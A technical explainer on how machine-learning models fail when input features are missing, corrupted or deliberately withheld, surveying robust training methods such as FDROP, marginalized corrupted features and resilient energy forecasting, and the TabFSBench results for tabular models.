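# How machine-learning models fail when input features are missing or corrupted, and how withholding features can be used against them

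## What it means for a model to lose part of its input

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. Each piece of input is a *feature*, such as a word count in an email, a pixel in a photograph, the result of a blood test, or a reading from a car's sensor. During *training*, a computer adjusts the rule until its predictions fit a set of examples with known answers. *Inference* is the use of the finished rule on new cases.

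New cases often lack some of the features that the training examples had, although the usual assumption is that the two will be alike. A sensor fails, a doctor never orders a test, an applicant leaves a box blank, or someone who wants a particular answer removes the input that would prevent it. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, describe how this happens in medicine. The developers of a diagnostic system may run every test on every patient in the training set. Once the system is in use, technical problems rule out some tests, and insurers pay for different tests for different patients. A contaminated blood sample turns a few results into noise and leaves the others intact.

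### A weighted sum and a threshold

The effect of a loss is easiest to see in a *linear classifier*. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold t, the classifier answers "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t.

Training sets the weights and the threshold. The distance between the total and the threshold serves as a rough measure of confidence.

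A simple spam filter might check each email for four words. Each feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. One word has a weight of 6, the other three have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 4. An email with all four words scores 9, and the filter blocks it. A real filter would also have negative weights, for words typical of legitimate mail, so losing a feature can raise or lower the score.

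### Missing, corrupted and unnoticed

A feature is *missing* if it has no value at inference, as when nobody ordered a lab test, and *corrupted* if its value is wrong, as when the sample was contaminated.

Dekel and colleagues show that a linear classifier with many redundant features can withstand corruption about as well as deletion, even though it goes on using the corrupted values. Features are *redundant* when the remaining ones carry the information of those that are lost. They assume that each corrupted feature takes a random value that averages zero, so the errors partly cancel. As a result, 100 corrupted features add roughly as much noise as ten would if their errors all pointed the same way. With enough redundancy, the signal from the intact features grows in direct proportion to their number. The argument depends on the errors being random, because an adversary who picks the false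 values can make them all point the same way.

It also matters whether the system can detect that a feature is missing. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) note that a deleted feature may be known to be unavailable, take random values, or stay at a constant. A constant is misleading when it is also a valid value, as when a dead pixel reads zero and looks like a dark spot in the scene.

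*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a large case of unnoticed missing data at a regional healthcare provider. The provider's electronic records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19. Public health data put the true share among the region's adults between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, without the provider being told. The records used the same entry for "not vaccinated" and "no information". *Imputation*, which fills in missing features with substitute values, requires knowing which entries are missing.

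Suppose the hospital adds a vaccination question to its intake form. The share of patients recorded as vaccinated jumps, though nobody's health has changed. Zhou and colleagues call this a *missingness shift*, meaning that which features are missing, or why they are missing, changes between training and use. They give an example of how badly such a shift can hurt a model when missing values aren't marked as missing. Two features are exact copies of each other, and both are closely tied to the outcome. In the training data, the first copy is nearly always missing and recorded as zero, while the second is nearly always present. In use, the pattern is reversed. The best linear model for the training data puts all its weight on the second copy, so in use it does no better than guessing the average outcome every time, even though the first copy contains the same information.

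The damage can be even worse when two features offset each other, as in another of their constructions. Let the first feature x₁ vary randomly with variance 1, let x₂ equal −10x₁ plus noise, and let the outcome be 10x₁ + x₂ plus noise, with both noise terms also of variance 1. The two large terms cancel, so guessing the outcome's average gives a mean squared error of only 2. A model with the correct weights does better still, as long as it has both features. If x₁ silently drops to zero, nothing offsets x₂, and the model's error rises to 101. Larger coefficients can make the ratio of this error to the error from guessing the average arbitrarily large.

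### What software does with a gap

When the system detects that a value is missing, someone still has to choose what to put in the sum, and that choice alone can change the result. Suppose part of an email arrives garbled, so the spam filter cannot determine whether the heavy word was there, but the three light words are present. If the software fills the gap with zero, the score is 3 and the email passes. If it uses the training average, and the heavy word occurred in 20% of training emails, the gap adds 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. The score is then 4.2, and the filter blocks the email.

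Another option is to add a marker, an extra feature that equals 1 when the value is missing. Training gives the marker its own weight, so the absence itself can affect the prediction. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether a blood value exceeds some level. Training can reserve one of the branches at each question for cases where the value is missing.

Developers often leave this choice to their software's defaults. In the widely used Python library scikit-learn, *SimpleImputer* fills gaps with the average unless the developer chooses another method. If the developer chooses a constant but doesn't specify one, numerical gaps become 0. The option to mark which values were missing is off by default. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the library's tree models learn a branch for missing values, while its linear model turns them into zeros.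 The trees also treat empty cells in a sparse table (a storage format that saves space by leaving out zeros) as missing. Converting the table to the ordinary format can turn those cells into true zeros, which may change the predictions.

Developers often rescale features so that each has an average of zero. *Missing and Unseen Levels Handling*, a documentation page for the modelling product Driverless AI, points out that replacing a missing value with the average is then the same as replacing it with zero.

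These methods are all weak at handling a feature that was never missing in training. SimpleImputer creates no marker for such a feature, even if values are missing later. The tree model in scikit-learn's *HistGradientBoostingClassifier* sends a case with that feature missing down whichever branch held the most training examples. This is a guess based on the typical case, and it was never tested in training. The same would happen with a sensor that worked throughout data collection and first failed on the road.

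For prediction, scikit-learn's *Imputation of missing values* recommends starting with a simple filling rule and adding a marker that shows which values were missing. More elaborate imputation often improves predictions only slightly, while the marker tends to help even when the gaps are random. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) urges more caution in using the pattern of gaps. The pattern carries extra information that can in principle make predictions more accurate, but if it changes after development, the resulting distortion may cancel the gain. This can happen when developers, trying to avoid gaps, include measurements that users of the model will not have.

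Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, prove that, with markers, the best predictor stays the same when the rate of gaps changes. The two positions are compatible because the proof covers only gaps that occur at random or depend on features that are always observed. When gaps are related to the hidden value itself, a change in the reasons for gaps changes what the marker means.

### Why a value is absent

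The *missingness mechanism* is the process that determines which features are absent. The statistician Donald Rubin sorted these mechanisms into three classes in 1976. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, illustrates the three classes with a weighing scale.

Values are *missing completely at random* when every object has the same chance of being skipped, as when a scale's batteries run out and some weights go unrecorded.

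If the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, some readings are more likely to be missing than others. But if the surface type is recorded and failures are random within each type, the observed data account for the difference. The standard name for this, *missing at random*, is confusing because the gaps follow a pattern, and "dependent on observed values" is clearer.

If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, whether a weight is missing depends on the weight itself. The recorded weights are then too low on average, and no one can tell this from the table alone. Such values are *missing not at random*, meaning that their absence depends on unobserved values.

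Analysts often cannot tell from the data whether a value's absence depends on the value itself, because checking would require the missing values. The University of York's *Types of missing data* gives the example of a study with missing depression scores. The analysts could rule out that the scores were missing completely at random, but could not tell whether the patients' other data explained the gaps.

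### Accident, withholding and attack

A missingness mechanism is a statistical pattern that doesn't show whether anyone wanted the value to be missing. Whether anyone did affects how the pattern will change when the model changes.

When features go missing by accident, nobody has chosen which ones to remove. Pixels die, samples spoil, and insurers decline to pay for tests. These losses need not be random. For example, a scale may fail under heavy objects. But they do not adapt to the model, so changing its weights does not change which pixels die.

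*Strategic withholding* means leaving out one's own data in order to get a better decision. The University of Michigan's survey guidelines give reported income as an example of a value whose absence may depend on the value itself. A survey respondent who skips the income question may only want privacy, but a loan applicant can also gain from skipping it. If the lender's software fills a blank with the average income, and a higher income helps the application, every applicant who earns less than the average does better by leaving the question blank.

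In an attack, someone removes, blocks or alters input to make the system fail at its purpose. Dekel and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the classifier's inner workings and chooses separately for each case which features to delete. Attacks are hard to distinguish clearly from withholding, since a spammer who drops a word from an email is also leaving out their own data. The difference is mostly whether the person is entitled to leave the data out. A university may make test scores optional for applicants, but mail providers don't permit spammers to evade their filters.

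### Average loss and worst-case loss

The earlier email with four spam words has a score of 9. If the spammer removes the heavy word, the score drops to 3, below the threshold of 4, and the email passes. Removing one light word lowers the score only to 8, and removing all three lowers it to 6, so the filter still blocks the email.

If the same total weight is spread evenly, each word counts 2.25 and the full email still scores 9. Removing any two words leaves 4.5, and the filter still blocks the email. Removing a third leaves 2.25, and the email gets through.

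The table gives the chance that the email passes when words disappear at random, and when an attacker chooses them.

| Words removed | Weights 6, 1, 1, 1: random | Weights 6, 1, 1, 1: attacker's choice | Four weights of 2.25: random | Four weights of 2.25: attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Average loss is the harm from random removal, and worst-case loss is the harm from the most damaging removal of the same size. The gap between them measures how exploitable a model is. If a tester deleted one random word from each of 1,000 such emails, about 250 would get past the lopsided filter, but a spammer who knows the weights could choose which word to delete and get all 1,000 through. This attack takes little computation. Globerson and Roweis show that, for a linear classifier, the K most damaging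 features to delete are the K that contribute most to the correct answer, so the attacker only has to sort the features by contribution.

The even weights have drawbacks. An email that contains only the heavy word scores 6 under the lopsided filter, which blocks it, but 2.25 under the even one, which lets it through. If that word is a much better sign of spam than the others, levelling the weights discards useful information. When three words vanish at random from a spam email, the even filter always lets it through, while the lopsided one still blocks it a quarter of the time.

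Ordinary training rewards accuracy on complete inputs, so it tends to weight a few features too heavily when they are very informative. Dekel and colleagues showed this with artificial data. They gave each case 20 features that predicted its label with about 20% error at best, then added two more that were exact copies of the label. With one copy removed at inference, a standard linear classifier still made no errors. With both removed, its error rate rose to 47.7%, close to chance, even though the other 20 features remained. A classifier trained to handle such deletions kept its error to 22%.

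Deleting features is also easier than forging them. A forger must produce a false value that the system will accept and that moves the score the right way, while blocking a feature may take only a piece of tape over a lens. In the four-word filter, no word has a negative weight, so a spammer gains nothing by adding text and can get through only by deleting words. Deletion does have limits, since an email stripped of every suspicious word may no longer sell anything. The analysis also needs a limit, because no classifier can withstand the loss of all its features. Studies of *worst-case deletion* therefore fix in advance how much the adversary may remove, either as a number of features or, in the version of Dekel and colleagues, as a cap on their total importance.

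## Spam filters trained for the deletion of their best words

A developer who can say how many features an adversary might remove can train a model to handle their removal. Globerson and Roweis developed a method for this, FDROP, in 2006, with spam as one of their main test cases. Spammers rewrite their emails in response to filters, so a word that marks spam in the training data may be gone a few months later.

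The method treats training as a game between a developer and an adversary. The developer chooses the weights of a linear classifier. The adversary, who knows the weights, then deletes up to K features from each email by setting them to zero, choosing separately for each email which features to delete. The developer looks for the weights that perform best against the most harmful deletions.

### The worst-case loss

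Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let w·x be the weighted sum. The classifier labels a message as spam if this sum is above zero. A constant feature that the adversary cannot delete replaces a separate threshold. The *margin*, y(w·x), is positive when the label is right and negative when it is wrong.

FDROP builds on the *support vector machine* (SVM), a standard way to train linear classifiers. The SVM measures failure by the *hinge loss*,

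[1 − y(w·x)]₊,

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. An email with a margin of at least 1 costs nothing, and each unit below that costs one. A wrong answer always costs at least 1, so the total hinge loss is never lower than the number of training errors.

The margin is a sum in which feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ. Deleting a feature removes only its own contribution, so the adversary deletes the K features that contribute most. Suppose five words contribute 1.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The margin is 2 and the loss is zero. With K = 2, the adversary deletes the first two words, which leaves a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.7.

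Writing sᵢ for the sum of the K largest contributions in email i, the worst-case hinge loss is

[1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ]₊.

FDROP minimises C times the sum of these losses, plus half the sum of the squared weights. The second term discourages large weights, and the constant C sets the balance between the two terms. When K = 0, FDROP is the ordinary SVM.

### Removing the inner maximum

The term sᵢ makes training difficult because it depends on which contributions are largest, which in turn depends on the weights still to be found. The developer's minimisation problem therefore contains the adversary's maximisation problem, and the unknown weights are multiplied by the unknown deletions.

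Globerson and Roweis first let the adversary delete fractions of features, as long as the fractions add up to K. This gives the adversary no advantage, because the best use of K deletions is still to spend them whole on the largest contributions. But it turns the adversary's problem into a *linear program*, in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. Such a problem has a *dual*, a minimisation with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to

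minimise K·zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, subject to zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

zᵢ can be read as a threshold counted once for each deletion, and vᵢⱼ as the amount by which a word's contribution exceeds that threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.7, the sum of the two largest contributions. Thresholds of 0 and 1 both give 2.2, and no threshold gives less than 1.7.

Now both problems are minimisations, so the computer can solve them together:

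minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + tᵢ]₊

subject to tᵢ ≥ K·zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

This is a *quadratic program*, with a quadratic goal and linear constraints, and standard software can find its best solution. But it needs a variable vᵢⱼ for every word in every email, so 1,000 emails with 1,000 possible words require about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an SVM. Globerson and Roweis put the practical limit at around a million variables.

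They also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example. This assumption is less pessimistic, and it would fit a camera with dead pixels better than it fits spam. The worst case is harder to compute, however, because it can no longer be found by sorting each example's contributions separately. Checking every possible set of K features works only when there are few sets, and with 57 features and K = 10 there are about 43 billion.

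### Trained for the worst case, tested on random deletions

Globerson and Roweis began with artificial data in which one of 20 features had a weight of 5 in the true rule and the others had −2. As they raised the probability of deleting the strong feature from a test case, the SVM's error rose, while the error of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

For a more realistic test, they used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They picked 12 pairs of digits that an SVM often confused, such as 4 and 9, trained on only 50 images per digit, and deleted up to 150 pixels from each test image. FDROP's accuracy fell less than the SVM's. During training, the adversary could make a 5 look like a 3 by deleting 50 well-chosen pixels.

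The spam tests used SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, and 5,000 emails from the mailbox of one of the two researchers. Training again used 50 emails. On SpamBase, FDROP beat the SVM even when no features were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the SVM had overfitted, learning chance patterns in its few training emails, or that the mail had changed over time. On the private mail, FDROP beat the SVM with up to 20 words deleted. With more deleted, both classifiers did no better than labeling every email legitimate.

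These tests deleted features at random, whereas FDROP trains against an adversary that deletes the most damaging ones. The results therefore show that worst-case training helps against accidental losses, but not how well it works against a spammer who knows the weights. Random deletion also affected the best K. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25, since losing 25 well-chosen pixels can do as much harm as losing many more at random. Globerson and Roweis found this value by trying several on held-out images with as many pixels deleted as in the test images, which a developer cannot do without knowing how many features will be missing.

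The game also leaves out spammers who add innocent words to exploit a filter's negative weights.

### A damage budget and a cap on the weights

FDROP counts every deleted feature equally. Dekel and colleagues instead give each feature a value, which can represent its importance or the cost of obtaining it, such as the price of a medical test. The adversary has a damage budget N and may delete any set of features whose total value is at most N.

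The method requires the classifier to be right by a margin for every set of features that could survive. Let P be the total value of all features minus the deletion budget N, so that P is the least value that can remain. If the surviving features have total value V, the margin should be at least V/P, and training minimises the average shortfall. With 57 features worth 1 each and a budget of 10, the required margin is 1 after ten deletions and 57/47, or about 1.21, when nothing is missing. The classifier must therefore be more confident when more of its input survives, which makes sense only if the features are redundant.

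Written out in full, this is a linear program with a constraint for every set of features that could survive, again billions per email. Dekel and colleagues use the dual to shrink it to a size proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The smaller program is exact when every feature has a value of 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number, and a close approximation otherwise. It still takes a lot of memory to solve, and on MNIST their solver needed a server with 16 GB.

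The other change is to the limit on the weights. An SVM penalises the sum of their squares, which allows one large weight if the others are small. Some methods instead penalise the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and produces a *sparse* classifier, one that uses few features. Sparse classifiers take little compute to run and are easy to read, but an adversary who can delete those few features can easily defeat them. Dekel and colleagues cap the size of the largest weight to produce a *dense* classifier, with its weight spread over many features. If no feature exceeds 1 and no weight may exceed 1, a score of 6 takes at least six features.

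The SVM's own penalty gives some protection against a different adversary, one who shifts the training points by a limited total distance. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010), a thesis that Globerson supervised, describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that SVM training is equivalent to preparing for this adversary. A small shift can change every feature slightly, whereas a deletion sets one feature to zero, however large it was.

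Dekel and colleagues also offer a cheaper method that looks at one example at a time. It is a version of the *perceptron*, one of the oldest learning algorithms:

1. The adversary removes the features whose loss does the most harm under the current weights, within the budget.
2. If the remaining margin is large enough, the weights stay as they are.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm nudges the weights of the surviving features towards the right answer and cuts back any weight that exceeds the cap.
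4. After the last example, it averages the weights from all the steps, and the average is the finished classifier.

This version needs a small, constant amount of memory. In the experiments it did better than the linear program when features were corrupted and somewhat worse when they were deleted. Dekel and colleagues consider it the more practical of the two.

Both methods have a mathematical bound on the error rate for new examples under attack, which FDROP lacks. The bounds loosen with more features and tighten with more training examples.

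### What happened when the adversary chose

In the experiment with two perfect copies of the label, the standard classifier, an SVM, failed without the copies, while the linear program held up. Dekel and colleagues had given each of the 20 ordinary features a value of 1 and each copy a value of 10, and set the budget to 20, enough to delete both copies or all 20 ordinary features. However, the linear program had help, because it could use these values to identify in advance which features mattered most.

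A 2008 conference paper by Dekel and colleagues first repeated the earlier protocol on real data, with 50 training examples and random deletions. Their linear program made clearly fewer errors than FDROP on both spam and digits. Because random deletion departs from the adversarial setting, they also ran tests in which a simulated adversary deleted the most useful features of each example. When all features had equal value, the adversary in the spam tests could delete up to about six, compared with 50 in the random tests. Even with so few deletions, the SVM did much worse than both robust methods.

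The longer journal version by Dekel and colleagues also tests a faster implementation of FDROP against the simulated adversary. It covers four datasets: tumour measurements with 10 features, SpamBase with 57, and two sets of digits with 256 and 784. The new methods beat the SVM in every test except one with corrupted tumour data, where all the classifiers did equally well. They beat FDROP only on the digits. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a dense classifier can still use the remaining pixels when some are missing or corrupted. The tumour and spam data are less redundant, and the new methods were indistinguishable from FDROP on both. Their advantage on spam in the earlier test, which used a tiny training set and random deletions, did not carry over to the larger test with an adversary.

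Even in images, redundancy gives limited protection. When Dekel and colleagues counted every MNIST pixel equally toward the adversary's deletion limit, a low limit was enough to ruin every classifier, including their own. They therefore weighted each pixel by how much it reveals about the digit, so deleting an informative pixel near the centre uses up more of the limit than deleting a blank one in a corner. They argue that an engineer could put more reliable sensors where they matter most. That is reasonable for hardware faults, but someone who covers part of an image with tape can cover the centre as easily as a corner. The good results on digits hold only if the difficulty of deleting each pixel matches its weight.

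For spam, Dekel and colleagues claim only that a dense filter gives the developer more time to respond. If spammers spoil a filter's features one by one, enough of them will eventually be useless that the developer will have to design new ones and retrain. A dense filter takes longer to reach that point.

### Training for the average deletion

Features usually go missing without anyone choosing which ones. In *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) argue that worst-case methods are complicated, slow and designed for a situation that rarely occurs. They instead minimise the average loss over random deletions.

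A model can be trained to tolerate missing features by making many copies of each training example, deleting different features at random from each copy, and training on all of them, but this multiplies the computation required. *Marginalized corrupted features* (MCF) instead calculates the average training loss over these random deletions directly, as if there were infinitely many copies.

For the squared loss, (w·x − y)², the calculation is short. Suppose each feature disappears with probability q, independently of the others, and that a surviving feature is divided by 1 − q so that its average stays the same. The average of a squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance. A feature that is either 0 or xⱼ/(1 − q) has a variance of xⱼ²·q/(1 − q). The average loss on one example is therefore

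(w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The first part is the ordinary loss on complete data. The second penalizes heavy reliance on any one feature. The penalty's multiplier is 1 at q = 0.5 and 9 at q = 0.9. For an email with all four words at q = 0.5, the penalty is 39 for the lopsided filter with weights 6, 1, 1 and 1, compared with 20.25 for a filter with four weights of 2.25.

The best weights then follow from a single formula:

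w* = (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + q/(1 − q) · D)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where D is a diagonal matrix with the sum of the squared values of each feature. Without the term containing D, this is ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear model. Training takes hardly any longer. For the logistic loss, which is more common in classification, no exact formula exists, so van der Maaten and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead. Each training step then takes about ten times as long as usual.

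MCF is closely related to *dropout*, a method for training neural networks that Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each training step. When applied to the input features of a linear model, it uses random samples to estimate the average that MCF calculates exactly. Neural networks are too non-linear for the exact calculation, so training relies on sampling. Modality dropout extends the method from single features to a whole kind of input, such as all the text or all the images.

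Like FDROP on SpamBase, MCF can help even when no features are missing. On Amazon product reviews, it cut the error on complete test data by up to 22%. The best deletion rates in training were surprisingly high, around 80% or 90%. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) attribute this to the small share of words in a review that express an opinion. Heavy deletion keeps the classifier from relying on the irrelevant words. The error rose steeply at deletion rates above 90%.

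They also compared MCF with FDROP on all ten MNIST digits, using the full 60,000 training images and deleting up to 90% of the test pixels at random. With half the pixels deleted, MCF improved on ordinary training by 40%, 47% or 60%, depending on the loss function. MCF with logistic loss beat FDROP at every deletion rate, and FDROP was only modestly better than the same kind of classifier without protection.

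Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst. The evidence supports them for random deletion, which is exactly what MCF trains for, but they did not test it against an adversary who picks which pixels to delete. As in the FDROP experiments, they tuned each method on held-out images with the same share of missing pixels as the test images.

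### Pessimism against a wrong guess

Average-case training needs a deletion rate for each feature. When the features come from sensors with known failure rates, a developer can use those rates, but a worst-case method cannot. The usual calculation treats deletions as independent, and real failures often are not. Suppose eight sensors each fail 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all eight fail together about four times in 100 billion readings. If a shared power line causes the failures, all eight could fail together 5% of the time. A model trained for independent failures would be almost completely unprepared for this.

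Worst-case training requires neither deletion rates nor an assumption that deletions are independent. It requires only a limit on how much damage the adversary can do, but that limit can also be wrong. If it is too low, the adversary can do more damage than the model was trained to withstand. If it is too high, the model is less accurate on complete inputs because it was trained for damage that never happens.

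The choice of training should depend mainly on whether someone is choosing which features to remove. A spammer will drop a different word once the filter changes, so deletion rates measured under the old filter soon become useless. A sensor's past failures are a fair guide to its future ones, and preparing for the most damaging combination sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily unless that combination is likely or very harmful. Neither kind of training provides a certificate, which is a proof that a particular prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of features are altered.

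### Wind forecasts with missing data feeds

Electricity forecasting falls between the two cases, because its data feeds may fail through faulty equipment, slow networks or cyberattacks. A bad forecast can be expensive for whoever has to balance supply and demand. In *Making Energy Forecasting Resilient to Missing Features*, Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues (2022) applied worst-case training to such forecasts and found that it protected them against losing their single most important feature. The fuller version, *Towards Resilient Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues, 2024), tested the approach on electricity prices, demand, wind power and solar power. Worst-case training beat imputation and came close to *retraining*, which means fitting a separate model without the missing features.

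Retraining is the natural standard of comparison because each model is as good as it can be for its own set of inputs. But every combination of missing features needs its own model, so 24 features that might go missing would require almost 17 million models.

In *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025) look for a compromise between one cautious model and millions of specialised ones. Their adversary removes the same features from the whole training set, as in the version of the game that Globerson and Roweis could not solve efficiently. They approximate the most damaging set of removals with a *greedy search*, which tries removing each feature in turn, keeps the removal that raises the loss most, and repeats this until it reaches the limit or the loss stops rising. The computer then adjusts the model to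 do better with those features missing and starts the search again.

They add two ways for the model to adapt when it is in use. The first is a table of corrections to the weights. If the latest reading from one wind farm is missing, for example, the corrections can shift weight to its earlier readings or to neighbouring farms. The weights w become w + Dα, where α marks the missing features with ones and D holds the corrections learned in training. (This D is unrelated to the one in MCF.) In a neural network, each layer has its own corrections.

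The second is to sort the possible combinations of missing features into groups and train separate weights for each group. Earlier work grouped them by the number of missing features, regardless of which ones they were. Stratigakos and Andrianesis use an algorithm that derives the groups from the data. It finds the feature whose absence increases the model's loss most, and separates the combinations where that feature is missing from those where it is available. It then picks the group with the largest relative gap between its best-case and worst-case loss, splits it in the same way, and repeats this until there are ten groups. When a feed fails, the system looks up the matching group and uses its weights, so nobody has to retrain the model under time pressure.

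They tested this on eight neighbouring wind farms in New York State, forecasting the output of a 100-megawatt farm between 15 minutes and four hours ahead. The 24 features were the three latest readings from each farm, taken every 15 minutes. A weather-based forecast was also always available. In the simulations, a working feed failed with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20% in each 15-minute period. In some simulations, a failed feed always came back after one period. In others, it stayed down with a probability of 80% or 90% in each period. At 90%, an average outage lasts two and a half hours.

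For gaps of a single period, the usual industry practice of repeating the last known value worked best, because a 15-minute-old reading is still a good guess. The adaptive models with learned groups did almost as well. During longer outages the last value becomes outdated, and repeating it did considerably worse than the adaptive models. The 2024 finding that robust training beats imputation therefore depends on how long the gaps last.

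Much of the benefit came from learning the groups. For the linear model with corrections, ten learned groups outperformed 25 groups defined by the number of missing features. The improvement was 39% for forecasts 15 minutes ahead, 22% at one hour, 8% at two hours and 7% at four hours. Once the groups were learned, the corrections to the weights made less difference.

Even the best method could not replace lost information. In the harshest setting, where each feed was down about two-thirds of the time, the linear model's typical error for 15-minute forecasts rose by about 5.6 percentage points, from 2.58% with complete data. For four-hour forecasts, it rose by only about 1.7 points, from 16.73%. The latest readings are less useful for predicting the wind four hours ahead, so losing them matters less.

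These outages were random, as in the 2006 spam tests, so the comparison is a better measure of protection against unreliable feeds than against sabotage. The method also requires a record of which readings are missing. If a broken feed keeps sending its last value as though it were new, the system will use the weights for complete data.

The same approach works for neural networks, with similar results in the wind tests. An earlier method for networks that forecast electricity demand had to solve a hard optimisation problem repeatedly during training, which the greedy search avoids. But the greedy search is not guaranteed to find the worst deletions for each example, as sorting the contributions is in the linear case. For example, a network might use the larger of two identical readings, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. A search that removes one feature at a time can then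 miss both, and the network never trains for the loss of the pair.

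## Tabular models tested with columns removed

FDROP and the later robust methods prepare a model for missing features during training, but ordinary models get no such preparation. Many ordinary models work on *tabular data*, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained 24 models on complete tables and then tested them with columns removed. They call a change in the available columns between training and use a *feature shift*. The benchmark covers only lost columns, because extra ones do not harm a model that ignores them.

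The twelve datasets range in size from 150 cases, each a flower, to more than 80,000. In four of them the model chooses between two answers, such as good or bad credit risk, in four it chooses among several classes, and in four it predicts a number, such as a laptop's price. The models fall into four families, made up of three tree-based models, 18 neural networks, the general language model Llama3-8B, and two language models adapted to tables, TabLLM and UniPredict. The language models read each row as text.

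Cheng and colleagues removed columns one at a time, starting with the most relevant, starting with the least relevant, or in random order. They measured relevance by the Pearson correlation between a column and the outcome, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the two follow a straight line. For random removal, they averaged the results over up to 10,000 combinations of columns at each level. They replaced the values in each removed column with the column's average in the training data, or with its most common value if it held categories.

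The table gives results for random removal on the two-class datasets. The gap is the average fall in accuracy, and the ranks are out of 24.

| Model | Rank, all columns | Gap, 20% removed | Gap, 60% removed | Rank, 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA (neural network) | 1 | 0.161 | 0.301 | 24 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 2 | 0.035 | 0.155 | 5 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 3 | 0.076 | 0.261 | 23 |
| Llama3-8B (language model) | 6 | 0.045 | 0.176 | 13 |
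| UniPredict (language model for tables) | 15 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 1 |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 24 | 0.016 | 0.078 | 20 |

*TabFSBench* defines the gap as a relative change, but *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures for XGBoost as absolute differences in accuracy. XGBoost started at an accuracy of 0.842, so its gap of 0.076 means a loss of 6.4 percentage points under the first definition or 7.6 under the second.

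UniPredict's advantage did not extend to the datasets with several classes. With 20% of columns removed, its gap on them was 0.135, about three times XGBoost's 0.043, although UniPredict's gap hardly grew as more columns were removed.

### Models with little to lose

A model can have a small gap because it was poor to begin with. With 20% of columns removed, TabTransformer lost less accuracy than UniPredict, but it was the least accurate of all the models on complete data. The same was true when the task was to predict a number. At 20%, CatBoost's error rose by 0.250 and that of DANets, a neural network, by only 0.001, but CatBoost was still the most accurate of the 20 models that could do the task, and DANets ranked 18th.

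On the credit dataset, five neural networks were right 69.5% of the time, however many columns Cheng and colleagues removed at random. With every column set to its average, all applicants look identical and a model can only give them all the same answer. These five models scored no better on complete data, so they had probably been approving nearly everyone already, and their gap of zero is probably not a sign of robustness. Another network, TabNet, improved from 52.5% to 69.5% when it lost all its columns. UniPredict scored 62.0% on complete data, which is also below the score of a constant answer.

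Accuracy can also stay the same when a model gets worse at ranking cases. SAINT, one of the five constant models, used the data to rank applicants, but its scores rarely crossed the threshold that would have changed its answer. *ROC-AUC* measures ranking as the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 80% of columns removed, SAINT's ROC-AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.606, while its accuracy didn't change.

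### Who benefits from average-filling

Cheng and colleagues filled missing columns with averages so that all models would face the same conditions, but this helps some models much more than others. They compared it with each model's usual way of handling gaps. With half the columns removed, a basic neural network scored 0.639 when the gaps were filled with zeros, its usual treatment, and 0.803 when they were filled with averages. Llama3-8B, which can leave a missing column out of its text, scored 0.720 that way and 0.677 with averages. Llama3-8B therefore looks more robust than the neural network when each uses its usual method, but less robust when both use averages.

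Filling a missing column with its average can also mislead a model whose weights stay fixed, because the filled column is no longer correlated with the others. Cheng and colleagues trained some models directly on the reduced tables, and these consistently outperformed models trained on the full tables. Part of the measured loss in performance therefore comes from the mismatch between training and use, and a developer can avoid that part by retraining.

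### Important columns and the damage from losing them

Across the twelve datasets, the damage grew roughly linearly with the summed correlations of the removed columns (r = 0.74). A linear fit explains about 55% of the variation in damage.

A simple case shows why the damage might add up in this way. Suppose that the outcome and all columns have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the columns are uncorrelated with one another. Least squares then gives each column j a weight equal to its correlation with the outcome, ρⱼ, and the mean squared error is

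1 − Σⱼ ρⱼ².

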